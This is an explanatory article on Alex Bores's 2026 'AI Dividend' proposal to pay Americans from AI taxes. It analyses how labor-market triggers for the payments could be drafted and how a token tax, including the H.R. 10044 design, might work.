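# Alex Bores's AI Dividend: a plan to pay Americans from taxes on AI

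## What Bores proposed and what he left open

The AI Dividend is a proposed federal program that would send direct payments to Americans if artificial intelligence (AI) displaces workers on a large scale. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who was then running for Congress, announced it on April 20, 2026. The money would come from a tax on the use of AI, government rights to buy shares in the leading AI companies, and changes to a tax code that in Bores's view favors machines over workers. He set out the plan in a short policy memo, not a bill, and lost his primary two months later.

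Proposals to give people cash in response to automation predate the current AI boom. The best known is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need or work, which Andrew Yang popularized in the 2020 Democratic presidential primary. Semafor reported that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have since backed versions of it. Unlike a standard basic income, Bores's plan would begin payments only when the economy shows signs of job displacement, and would fund them with revenue from AI.

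### Bores and the RAISE Act

Bores was born in Manhattan in 1990. He studied industrial relations and economics at Cornell University and earned a master's degree in computer science at Georgia Tech. From 2014 to 2019 he worked at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses. He says he left because of its work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement. He has represented part of the Upper East Side in the Assembly since January 2023.

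Bores is best known for co-writing the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required those companies to publish safety plans. It also barred them from releasing models that risked mass casualties or billion-dollar damages, according to Tech Brew (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul weakened the bill considerably before signing it that December. Companies must now report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026). The act doesn't address wages or jobs, so the AI Dividend was a new policy area for Bores.

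Bores entered the race for New York's 12th Congressional District, in the middle of Manhattan, in October 2025. Super PACs with AI industry money spent heavily against him, and fellow assemblymember Micah Lasher won the June primary (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). In September, Bores was pressing Democrats to agree on a common position on AI, according to Gioino's *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (2026).

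### Earlier versions of the idea

The name predates Bores's plan by almost three years. In *The AI Dividend* (2023), Barath Raghavan, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, and Bruce Schneier, who writes on computer security, proposed a licensing fee on whatever a generative AI model produces, charged when the output is generated. Companies with more than $10 million in yearly revenue and foreign providers of any size would pay the fee. A product would be exempt only if it was made entirely with private data whose creators had explicitly agreed to that use. Companies would send the fees each month to a fund at the Department of Commerce, which would divide the money equally among all US adults each quarter. Administrative costs would be capped at 1 percent of the amount paid out. The first payment would be a paper check so that people would notice it.

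Raghavan and Schneier argue that technology companies owe the public compensation for using its writing and data without paying. Everyone would get the same share because nobody can work out whose contribution mattered most to a given model. They expressly left the question of harm to Congress and the regulators, so their dividend has no starting condition. A nurse with a secure job and a laid-off copywriter would get identical checks from the first quarter on.

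Bores came to the idea out of worry about jobs. In December 2025 he said that if AI companies were producing "truly untold riches," the country would have to find a way to give workers and families some stability. He said a universal basic income would be part of the solution but not "the sole answer" (Zeballos-Roig, 2025, *AI is coming for jobs*).

Two months later he released an eight-point plan for national AI policy that ranged from children's safety to data centers and included an "AI dividend" in its section on labor. Reporters described the dividend's funding differently. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) described a tax on large AI companies, while NBC News Clone's *The candidate at the center of the brewing midterm AI war*, a copy of an NBC News report, gave the source as productivity gains. Those are different things to tax, since a company can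 be large and profitable without making anybody more productive. The labor section also called on companies to report job losses caused by AI. Such reports matter to the dividend because a program that waits for displacement needs a way to measure it.

### The April 2026 plan

The fullest first-hand account is an article that Bores wrote for Citizens Union, a New York civic group. Bores, in *AI Is Moving Fast*, names three triggers, a trigger being a measured economic condition that starts (or stops) payments without a new vote:

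- a sustained decline in labor force participation, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one;
- "wage compression in affected sectors";
- a rapid rise in productivity due to AI without matching job growth.

Economists generally use "wage compression" to mean a narrowing gap between high and low pay. Bores does not define the term, but he probably means pay that stagnates or falls where AI does more of the work. He joins the three conditions with an "or," so any one of them would apparently be enough to start the program. He writes that the start should be automatic so that the program responds to "real-world conditions, not political discretion."

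The first source of revenue Bores proposes is a token tax, a "modest tax on commercial AI consumption" measured in tokens, so that revenue grows as businesses use more AI. A token is a small unit of text or other data, often a word or part of one, that AI models process and providers use for billing.

He also proposes that the government take stakes in the major AI companies through warrants. A warrant is a right to buy newly issued shares from a company at a fixed price, called the strike price. Bores specifies out-of-the-money warrants, whose strike price is above the current share price. If a share trades at $100 and the strike price is $300, the government gains nothing unless the share price passes $300. If it reaches $500, the government gains $200 per share.

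The remaining source is tax reform. Businesses usually deduct the cost of equipment over several years, which is called depreciation, but bonus depreciation lets them deduct the whole cost at once. When they pay wages, they owe half of the payroll tax for Social Security and Medicare, and the worker owes the other half. Bores calls this combination "exactly backwards." He would cut depreciation for AI investment "when it leads to less work" and make it cheaper to hire people.

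This last item is an odd funding source. Limiting a deduction raises money, but making hiring cheaper presumably costs the Treasury money, and Bores does not estimate the net effect. In his statement to Semafor, however, he listed only the token tax and the equity stakes as paying for the dividend, and presented the tax reform as an additional measure.

When a trigger is met, the revenue would go to direct payments, to education and help for workers changing jobs, and to the government's capacity to oversee AI. The memo's wording for the last use is to "govern AI safely and fund independent oversight," as quoted in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* on the day of the launch.

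### His reasons

In the memo, Bores called the dividend "an insurance policy" rather than "a punishment for innovation," and he told Axios that nobody takes out fire insurance because they expect a fire. He is careful never to predict mass unemployment, and the comparison lets him argue for acting now without doing so.

Bores accepts that for decades new technologies created more jobs than they destroyed. He argues that AI is different, and worth insuring against, because the people building it are "explicitly trying to automate all human labor," as the memo puts it in a passage quoted in *House Candidate Unveils Plan to Pay Americans Who Face AI Job Displacement*, a copy of a Gizmodo report. Their aim is weak evidence of the outcome, and Bores himself says the companies may not succeed. His argument requires only a serious chance of a loss too large to face unprepared. Readers who put that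 chance near zero, or who think existing unemployment benefits would be enough, have little reason to accept it. Bores told Axios that companies that believe their own warnings about jobs should support the plan, and that if they do not, their talk of sharing the wealth is "window dressing."

Bores also made a fiscal argument. Payroll taxes depend on wages, so if AI takes over paid work, that revenue shrinks just as more people need help. In the memo, he called it "sound fiscal management" to tax AI instead of wages, since AI is growing and wages in that scenario would not be.

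Bores also argues that the public helped to build AI, writing that the wealth of the AI companies "is built off our data, our ideas, our work." Raghavan and Schneier made a similar case in 2023. This argument fits badly with the insurance argument. If companies owe the public for its data, they owe it today, whether or not anyone has lost a job, and a trigger only delays the payment. Insurance would presumably go to the people who suffered the loss, and the origin of the training data would hardly matter. The two arguments can be reconciled, since the public's contribution could explain why AI companies should pay and why everyone should share, while the risk to jobs explains when the payments are needed most. Bores does not spell this out, and the resulting law would depend on which argument its drafter took more seriously.

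His last reason is that he thinks it will be much harder to claim a share of the wealth once a few companies have captured it.

### Who would be paid

Some reports described a narrower program than the one Bores proposed. *House Candidate Unveils Plan to Pay Americans Who Face AI Job Displacement* describes the government paying "Americans whose jobs are replaced by AI." This reading may have come from Bores's memo, which describes direct payments that start "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers." But that condition determines when the payments start, not who receives them. In his own article and his statement to Semafor, Bores writes of direct payments to Americans without requiring that they have lost a job, and the memo's list of what people might do with the money includes caring for family and starting something new. His earlier support for a basic income also suggests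 that he did not mean to limit the payments to displaced workers.

According to the same report, the program would start when the government decides that AI has begun to displace workers in earnest. But Bores wants it to start without any official having to make that decision.

Bores has not said whether "Americans" means every resident, every adult citizen, every taxpayer or every household below some income, so the broad reading is only one interpretation.

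### What is missing

Bores has outlined what would trigger the AI Dividend, but he has given no figures for the trigger, the taxes that would fund it or the payments.

| Part of the plan | What Bores specified | What he left open |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Three conditions, any one apparently sufficient | The thresholds, the statistics to use, how long a decline must last, when payments stop |
| Token tax | "Modest," on commercial AI use | The rate, whether to charge per token or as a share of the price, what counts as commercial |
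| Warrants | Out-of-the-money, in major AI companies | How many, at what strike price, in which companies, and what the companies get in return |
| Tax code | Less depreciation for AI that reduces work, cheaper hiring | The size of either change, and how to tell that an investment reduced work |
| Payments | Direct, to Americans | The amount, the frequency and who is eligible |
| Training and oversight | A share of the revenue | How large a share |
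| Administration | Nothing | Which agency collects the money, judges the triggers and sends the payments |

Brevity does not fully explain the plan's gaps. Raghavan and Schneier set out a schedule of fees, a collecting agency, a payment calendar, a definition of who receives the money and a cap on overhead in about a page, though their scheme was simpler, with one source of revenue and no trigger. Bores can fairly cite the speed of the technology in his defense. When he released his February plan, he said that most of it might need reworking, but that lawmakers would never catch up without "a stake in the ground", according to NBC News Clone.

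Bores writes that revenue flows to its three uses once the thresholds are met, but he does not say whether the government starts collecting the token tax before then. This omission affects nearly all the others. If collection starts earlier, a reserve builds up in good years and the first payments can be substantial, but businesses would pay a new tax, perhaps for many years, toward a program that might never start. If collection starts only once the thresholds are met, the fund is empty when people first need it, and the payments can be no larger than what the tax brings in from month to month. Either way, the government has to acquire the warrants before the boom they are supposed to capture, while the share price is still below the strike price.

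## Deciding when the payments start

For the AI Dividend to start automatically, Congress would have to turn Bores's three conditions into precise rules. Applying such a rule to past data would partly test it. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a rule that would have started payments in 2003 or 2011 responds to something other than generative AI.

### Participation in the labor force

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys households every month and publishes the participation rate early in the following month, so a trigger based on the rate could respond quickly. In November 2026 the rate was 61.8 percent, down from 62.5 percent a year earlier, according to the BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026).

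The rate has fallen much further than that for reasons other than AI. It went from about 67 percent in 2000 to about 62.5 percent in 2015, as baby boomers began to retire, young people stayed in school longer and the 2008 financial crisis put millions out of work. Suppose Congress had defined a sustained decline as an annual average at least one percentage point below the average three years earlier. Applied to the official series, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A-1. Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population* (2026), that rule would have started payments in 2010, continued them through 2015 and restarted them in 2020.

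The same rule would have stopped payments in 2016, when participation was still more than four points below its 2000 level. Comparing participation with its recent level detects only an ongoing fall. If AI permanently pushed people out of work, payments would end within about three years of the last losses, even though those people still had no jobs. Congress could instead compare participation with its level on the day the law passed, but then an aging population alone would eventually start the payments.

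Economists usually correct for aging by counting only people aged 25 to 54, called prime-age workers, because few of them are students or retirees. Under the one-point rule, prime-age participation would have started payments from 2011 to 2013 but not during the pandemic, and 2003 is a borderline case. This is an improvement, but those payments would have had nothing to do with AI. The investment firm PIMCO, citing research by the economist David Autor, notes that some prime-age men left the labor force as manufacturing declined.

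A drafter could also use the share of prime-age people who have a job. The Dangerous Economist (2026), a blog, reports that every past fall in the 12-month average of this measure has overlapped a recession. Because the measure detects recessions well, it is a poor way to detect job losses caused by AI. Both prime-age measures also leave out everyone under 25, and the strongest evidence of harm from AI so far concerns people in their early twenties.

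Even the past year's decline in participation is partly a statistical artifact. Each January the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) adopts new population estimates but does not revise earlier figures to match. The BLS calculates that the January 2026 change alone lowered participation by 0.4 percentage point, more than half of the year's 0.7-point drop. In *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026), the economist Guy Berger notes that the published figures show the labor force shrinking by a million people in a year, while an experimental BLS series that corrects for the change shows it growing by 337,000. He recommends using the corrected series. The St. Louis Fed's *What's Behind the Sharp Drop in Labor Force Participation?* (2026) likewise attributes most of the fall in the first half of 2026 to the new population estimates and to aging, although it also found a sharp drop among prime-age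 workers.

A law could name the corrected series, but it would also have to say who may fill in missing months and how. The BLS collected no household data for October 2025, during the government shutdown, so The Dangerous Economist used the average of September and November. That is reasonable for a blog, but Congress would have to set the rule if billions of dollars depended on the number.

### Pay in affected sectors

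Taken literally, Bores's term "wage compression" could start payments because junior workers are earning more. *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), a research review from the International Center for Law & Economics, reports that AI helps less-experienced workers most, which narrows the skill gap within an occupation. If pay follows skill, junior workers' pay would rise closer to that of senior workers. "Falling pay" or "pay growing more slowly than elsewhere" would be better wording.

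The BLS publishes average hourly earnings by industry every month, but AI affects occupations, and one industry contains many of them. A bank, for example, employs programmers, tellers and security guards. Pay data by occupation come out only once a year, about a year after the period they describe.

Average pay can also rise when demand for workers falls. If a company stops hiring junior designers, its average pay goes up because more of its remaining staff are senior and higher paid. The Employment Cost Index, a quarterly BLS measure, largely avoids this problem by tracking pay for a fixed mix of jobs, and is probably the best available choice.

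Inflation could also trigger the payments by mistake. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that hourly pay rose 3.0 percent in the year to November while prices rose about 3.7 percent. A trigger based on pay falling behind prices would therefore start the payments now, even if AI had nothing to do with it. Comparing pay in affected sectors with pay in the rest of the economy removes inflation from the calculation, but someone has to list the affected sectors.

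That list would soon be out of date. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs wrote that AI's effects on hiring were limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. By late October, a Goldman memo described effects in finance, telecommunications and administrative services, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). Congress could let an agency update the list, but that would introduce some of the discretion that Bores wants to avoid.

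### Productivity growth without hiring

Productivity here means output per hour worked, which the BLS publishes quarterly, about five weeks after the quarter ends. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and the release gave no detail on the causes, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

Early productivity figures are unreliable. The BLS first put second-quarter growth at 1.4 percent, as Newsroom America reported, but by November 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026) showed 2.1 percent for that quarter. Whether growth passed a 2 percent threshold would have depended on when someone checked.

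Job counts are revised even more. The BLS cut its estimate of 2025 job growth from 584,000 to 181,000, according to Wichita Liberty's *January 2026 Jobs Report*. BLS economists Manning and Mance acknowledge in *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics* that fewer employers now answer the survey behind these counts. The government could hardly ask households to return checks after a revision, so the law should use an average over at least a year and state which version of a figure counts.

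The larger problem, which better data would not solve, is that this pattern has occurred before. Productivity grew by about 4 percent in 2002 and again in 2003, but employers kept cutting jobs until August 2003, almost two years after the recession had ended. Economists called it a jobless recovery. In 2010, after the financial crisis, productivity grew by more than 3 percent while average employment fell, and participation was more than a percentage point lower than three years earlier. Payments would have started that year even if Bores's plan had required both conditions instead of either one.

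The phrase "matching job growth" needs a definition too. Employers added an average of 47,000 jobs a month in the three months to November 2026, which would once have been alarmingly low. But the economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), says that with net immigration near zero, this is enough by most estimates to keep unemployment from rising. A fixed benchmark of, say, 100,000 jobs a month would count a smaller inflow of workers as a shortage of work. Measuring employment as a share of the working-age population avoids that mistake.

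### What AI has done to jobs so far

The clearest evidence of harm concerns young workers. Economists at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab studied monthly records from ADP, which runs payroll for many US employers. They compared workers in occupations where AI can do much of the work, such as software development, with workers of the same age in less exposed occupations. Their first study, in August 2025, found a 13 percent relative decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. A study from the lab a year later found a shortfall of about 19 percent, according to *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026).

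The 2025 study also compared workers within the same firm, so struggling companies that employ many programmers alone do not explain the result. Other shocks to the same occupations, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology, are harder to rule out. A relative decline also does not translate directly into lost jobs, because a 23-year-old who would have become a programmer may be working at something else.

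In spring 2026, Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was causing a net loss of 16,000 jobs a month nationwide. As of June, its model-based estimate was about 11,000 a month in the industries that AI affects, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The bank's December update instead lists 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. It also estimates that construction jobs exposed to data centers have grown by 319,000 more than the normal trend since 2022. Subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading, because the layoff count omits jobs that companies chose not to fill, and the construction work ends when the buildings are finished.

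Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman found displaced workers aged 35 and over are hurt most, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer. A trigger limited to ages 25 to 54 would count many of these workers but miss the youngest graduates who never got hired.

A review by the International Center for Law & Economics found little evidence of economywide job loss or falling wages in most datasets through 2024 and 2025. The effects that did appear were mostly at entry level. In Senate testimony in June, Rinehart (2026) said that large gains on individual tasks do not automatically lead to higher productivity or wages, partly because companies adopt AI unevenly. The review's data are getting old for a technology that changes this fast. Its conclusion is compatible with the Stanford results because a large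 effect on a small group barely changes a national average.

If AI reduces employment by 11,000 jobs a month and everyone affected leaves the labor force, that is 132,000 people a year out of an adult population of 276 million. The participation rate would fall by about 0.05 percentage point a year, but the BLS rounds the published rate to the nearest 0.1. A one-point fall would take about 20 years. If Goldman is roughly right, Bores's participation trigger can't detect AI's present effect, and any movement in the rate today has other causes.

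### Should the law ask about the cause?

Bores's wording is inconsistent about whether AI must be the cause. His participation condition does not mention AI, while the other two refer to "affected sectors" and "AI-driven productivity." His memo ties the payments to displacement by AI. None of the official data series records why a job disappeared, so a law that requires proof of AI's role would need another source of evidence.

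Congress could require employers to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, as a bill described by Fortune (2026) would do. Voluntary reports give some idea of what those figures would look like. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 announced job cuts that employers blamed on AI in May 2026, a record and about 40 percent of that month's total. In October it counted 1,265. This 97 percent drop in five months more likely reflects a few large announcements in the spring, or a change in how companies explained their cuts, than a fall in AI's real effect on employment.

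Honest employers would struggle with the question too. Andy Challenger of the same firm said in April that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, it is replacing "the money for those roles." A company that lays off staff to pay for computing power has arguably cut jobs because of AI, even if AI doesn't do the work those people did. And if employers' reports could help start a program funded by taxes on AI, companies that sell or rely on AI would have a reason to attribute their layoffs to something else.

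Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do so again, most of AI's damage will arrive during a recession, when it is hard to tell which job losses AI caused. A law that required proof that AI was the cause would then delay the money just when displaced workers needed it.

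A drafter could avoid asking employers by starting payments when employment in occupations highly exposed to AI falls well behind employment in other occupations, a comparison the Stanford economists make. This is the most defensible way to require attribution to AI, but it still needs an official list of exposed occupations. It could also start payments during a boom, if exposed occupations were growing but others were growing faster.

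If the trigger ignores cause, the AI Dividend would at times become a recession program, with AI companies paying for pandemics and banking crises. They could fairly object to covering losses that AI did not cause. But a household that has lost its income needs the money whatever the reason, and a rule without a causal test can use published numbers, as Bores says he wants. On balance, it seems better to leave cause out of the trigger and set the threshold high enough, or the waiting period long enough, that a mild recession would not start the payments. Congress should then admit that a severe recession would start them.

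In *Resilient by Design*, the economist Ioana Marinescu proposes extended unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for workers displaced by AI, alongside a small cash benefit for everyone that could grow if jobs became scarce throughout the economy. Only the help for displaced workers would require deciding whether AI caused someone's job loss. Because everyone would already be receiving the universal benefit, a badly chosen threshold for increasing it would affect only the size of the payments. H.R. 10044, a House bill on taxing AI, takes a similarly gradual approach to revenue, with a tax rate that rises with unemployment.

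### Triggers Congress already knows

Congress has written automatic triggers before. Under a 1970 law, unemployed people can draw benefits for extra weeks when unemployment in their state is high. The basic test requires the share of covered workers receiving benefits to be at least 5 percent and at least 20 percent above its average for the same weeks of the previous two years.

The second part of that test caused a problem after the financial crisis, when unemployment stayed high but stopped rising. States were about to lose the extra weeks of benefits while millions of people were still out of work, so in December 2010 Congress let them compare their unemployment rate with the rate three years earlier instead. A dividend for people whom AI had permanently displaced would have the same problem, and a temporary fix would not be enough.

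The U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), a bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in July 2025, supplies most of the details that Bores left out. It would extend benefits when unemployment averages at least 5.5 percent over three months, either in a state or nationally. It would also extend them when the national three-month average rises at least 0.5 percentage point above its lowest level in the preceding 12 months. This second test is the Sahm rule, named after the economist Claudia Sahm.

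Once the half-point rule has started the extra benefits, it stops them only when the average:

- has fallen for at least two months in a row;
- is below 5.5 percent;
- is less than 1.5 points above its level when the benefits started.

The BLS would have to state in every monthly jobs report whether the half-point condition held. That is close to the automatic start Bores describes. It would not remove politics entirely, because more would depend on each report, and President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner in August 2025 after a weak one. The rule can also give a false alarm, as it did in July 2024, when unemployment rose past the half-point mark largely because more people, many of them immigrants, were looking for work, and no recession followed.

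Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii has proposed a slower trigger aimed at AI. His draft would start "an automatic, whole of government response" if national unemployment stayed above 5.5 percent for two consecutive quarters, according to an Axios report relayed in *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026). The six-month wait would filter out brief scares, but people would go without help during that time.

All of these rules miss people who give up looking for work, because they no longer count as unemployed. If AI discouraged enough people, unemployment would fall and the benefits could stop. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute thinks something like this happened in November 2026, when the rate fell to 4.0 percent. She writes in *A weakening labor market* that it fell for the "wrong" reasons as workers left the labor force. But the number of people outside the labor force who wanted a job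 fell by 547,000 that month, which is some reason to doubt that many workers had become discouraged. Still, the problem is real, and it is a good argument for Bores's choice to use labor force participation instead of unemployment.

### Testing the thresholds

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) sets out four scenarios for the next 30 years, without assigning them probabilities. In the most severe, AI speeds up productivity growth, and all the additional income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. Job losses gradually leave unemployment 2 percentage points higher and labor force participation 4 points lower than they would otherwise be. That fall in participation is about as large as the one between 2000 and 2015, but it would add to the decline caused by an aging population.

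Unemployment would rise from today's 4.0 percent to 6.0 percent, passing 5.5 percent only after three-quarters of that increase. If participation fell at the same pace, it would be down 3 points by then. In the economists' milder scenario with job losses, unemployment rises by 1 point and participation falls by 1 point. Unemployment would then peak at 5.0 percent, and neither Schatz's trigger nor Wyden's 5.5 percent rule would be met, although 2 percent fewer people would be working, or more than 3 million at present employment levels.

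The speed of the change matters just as much. The half-point rule would trigger in the severe scenario only if the whole 2-point rise took about three years or less. If the rise were spread over 30 years, it would be less than 0.1 point a year, and the rule would never trigger. The one-point participation rule would trigger if the 4-point fall took 12 years or less.

| Trigger | Would it have fired since 2000 without AI? | Severe scenario | November 2026 |
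|---|---|---|---|
| Participation at 16 and over, one point below three years earlier | 2010–2015, 2020–2021 | Yes, if the fall takes 12 years or less | Borderline, because of the January correction |
| The same rule for ages 25 to 54 | 2011–2013, perhaps 2003 | Depends on whose jobs disappear | No |
| Productivity up more than 3 percent in a year while payrolls shrink | At least 2002, 2003 and 2010 | Possible | No |
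| Unemployment at 5.5 percent over three months (Wyden) | Yes, around each recession | Yes, but late | No |
| Unemployment above 5.5 percent for two quarters (Schatz) | Yes, around each recession | Yes, and later still | No |
| Unemployment up half a point within a year (Wyden) | Yes, in each recession, and again in 2024 | Only if the rise takes about three years or less | No |

No single rule handles both a sudden shock and a slow decline, so a careful law would probably need two. A rule like the half-point rule could cover the sudden shock. For the slow decline, Congress could compare participation with a forecast made when the law passed, and the Congressional Budget Office already publishes long-range forecasts that allow for aging. A trigger set 1 point below such a forecast would fire a quarter of the way into the severe scenario and at the end of the milder one. Payments would also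 continue for as long as people stayed out of work. The law's drafters would have to correct for the January population changes, which in 2026 alone would have used up 0.4 points of the 1-point margin.

### Would payments start today?

A carelessly written version of any of Bores's three conditions might start the payments now. The published labor force participation rate fell by 0.7 percentage point in a year, which would satisfy a rule requiring a half-point drop. Since August the rate has been between 61.6 and 61.9 percent, or 0.7 to 1.0 point below its 2023 average, close to the one-point threshold in the table. Pay is falling behind prices. Productivity grew at a 3.6 percent annual rate in the third quarter, and employers added only 3,000 jobs in September.

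Under a careful version of the test, the payments would almost certainly not start now. After the January correction, participation is down about 0.3 point over the past year. According to Berger, 80.7 percent of people aged 25 to 54 had a job in November, slightly below the 80.9 percent that Employ America reported for January, the highest of the current economic cycle. Productivity grew by 2.1 percent over the full year to the third quarter, about the postwar average, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Unemployment is half a point lower than it was a year ago. The pay condition is the hardest to judge, because no official series yet compares pay in occupations exposed to AI with pay in the rest.

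In *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Goldman expects employers to keep hiring and firing few people for another year. If that is right, a well-drafted trigger would probably stay off through most of 2027 unless a recession came first.

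## Designing a tax on AI use

Bores's phrase "commercial AI consumption" could mean AI that companies sell, rather than models that people run for free on their own machines, or it could mean AI used by businesses rather than households. The wording Axios quotes from the policy memo, a "modest tax on AI consumption," doesn't settle which he means. The difference matters because some economists would tax only what households buy, while most people who worry about jobs want to tax AI at work.

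Several technology executives support some version of the idea. Bill Gates called in August for a tax on tokens and robots, arguing that the present tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines," according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of models, though he said it was not in his economic interest. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, says his company would be willing to pay a 10 percent surcharge on its token bills.

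### Counting tokens or taxing their price

In May 2026, the investor Mark Cuban proposed charging commercial AI providers a fixed amount of less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to Digital Today. A 50-cent charge would add 3.3 percent to the price of a model that sells for $15 per million tokens and 100 percent to the price of one that sells for 50 cents. The first model would then cost 15.5 times as much as the second, down from 30 times, so the tax would push customers toward expensive models even for routine work.

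The problem grows as prices fall. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, estimates that token prices fell roughly 200-fold a year for two years running. That figure presumably describes the price of a fixed level of ability, because the newest models have not become cheaper nearly that fast. At a 200-fold annual decline, a $15 price would drop to 7.5 cents within a year, and a 50-cent tax would be almost seven times the price. Congress could keep lowering the tax, but revenue would shrink unless use grew as fast as prices fell.

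A fixed charge also depends on what counts as a token, which AI companies decide. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that the same sentence produces different numbers of tokens depending on its language and on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into pieces. A company that redesigned its tokenizer to produce 20 percent fewer tokens for the same work would cut its tax by 20 percent. "If you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble," says a critic quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*.

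Taxing a percentage of the price avoids most of this. If a company doubles the size of its tokens and doubles the price of each, a 3 percent tax collects the same amount. If prices fall, the tax falls with them. Irwin and colleagues, otherwise the most committed defenders of counting tokens, also propose a percentage. At a rate of 10 percent, a provider that bills $1 would owe 10 cents.

Their choice of a percentage tax weakens one of their arguments for a token tax over a compute tax, which would charge for the computation that AI requires. Suppose a provider finds a way to write the same 1,000 tokens of website code with half the computation. They argue that the compute tax would fall by half, although the code replaces as much human work as before, while the token tax would stay the same. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but a percentage tax would also fall if the provider passed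 its savings on to customers.

If the tax is a percentage of the price, it is close to a sales tax on AI, and the government can mostly calculate it from the provider's invoices. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a token tax and a tax on AI revenue as separate options, but they are nearly the same for AI sold at the market price. They differ when a company gives AI away or uses its own.

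### How H.R. 10044 works

The most developed proposal in Congress, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, combines the two. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on August 6, 2026, with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. The House referred the bill to the Committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026).

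Each year a company would owe the larger of two amounts, as summarized in PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*:

- 2 percent of the fair market value of the tokens it processes;
- 3 percent of what it receives for AI services, plus the value of certain transactions with related companies.

If V is the market value of the tokens a company processes and R is its revenue, the tax is the larger of 0.02V and 0.03R. A company that sells every token at the market price has V equal to R, so it pays 3 percent of its revenue. The token calculation gives the larger tax only when V is more than one and a half times R. For example, a provider might process $200 million worth of tokens, give half of them to free users and earn $100 million from the rest. The tax would be $3 million based on revenue and $4 million based on tokens, so the provider would owe $4 million.

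Casar gives another reason for having two measures. In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, he said that taxing the higher of the two would stop companies from "rapidly changing the definition of a token." But the bill taxes the value of tokens, not their number, and a new definition changes that value only if the government is slow to update its price estimate. The token measure seems more useful for taxing AI that companies give away or sell far below the market price.

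Companies can also avoid a tax based only on AI revenue by understating that revenue. For example, a software company that sells office programs and an AI assistant for one monthly fee can attribute most of the fee to the office programs. To lower its tax under H.R. 10044, it would also have to understate its token count, and understating both is harder than understating revenue alone.

The rates of 2 and 3 percent apply while the unemployment measure U-4 is at or below 5 percent, and they rise by formula above that. U-4 includes the officially unemployed and discouraged workers, who want a job but have stopped looking because they believe there is none for them. It is usually only a few tenths of a point above the official unemployment rate, which was 4.0 percent in November, so the tax would start at its lowest rates. U-4 doesn't include people who retire early or go back to school because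 the jobs have gone.

The rate would also rise whatever caused the unemployment. In an ordinary recession, AI companies and their customers would face a higher tax just as sales were falling, which is the opposite of what governments usually try to do. *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026) compares the idea to the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes telephone service for low-income households through a fee on phone companies that changes every quarter to match the program's needs. Those needs are fairly steady, whereas the cost of replacing lost jobs could double within a year.

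Bores left open whether to collect the tax before the payments begin. H.R. 10044 would do so through a rising rate, collecting a small amount in good times and more in bad ones. Sales would become taxable one year after the bill became law. Weinberg would also start collecting early, but he would keep the money in a fund reserved by law for displaced workers and decide later how to spend it. He objects to plans that specify direct payments and triggers in advance, since nobody yet knows which industries will lose jobs or when. That is a fair criticism of Bores's plan, but a large fund with no fixed use would tempt every later Congress to spend it on something else, despite the legal restriction.

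### Who pays and who escapes

H.R. 10044 would tax companies that develop, sell access to or modify certain foundation models (large, general-purpose models that others use to build products). According to PRIA's summary, the bill would exclude some research and nonprofit uses and let the Treasury suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

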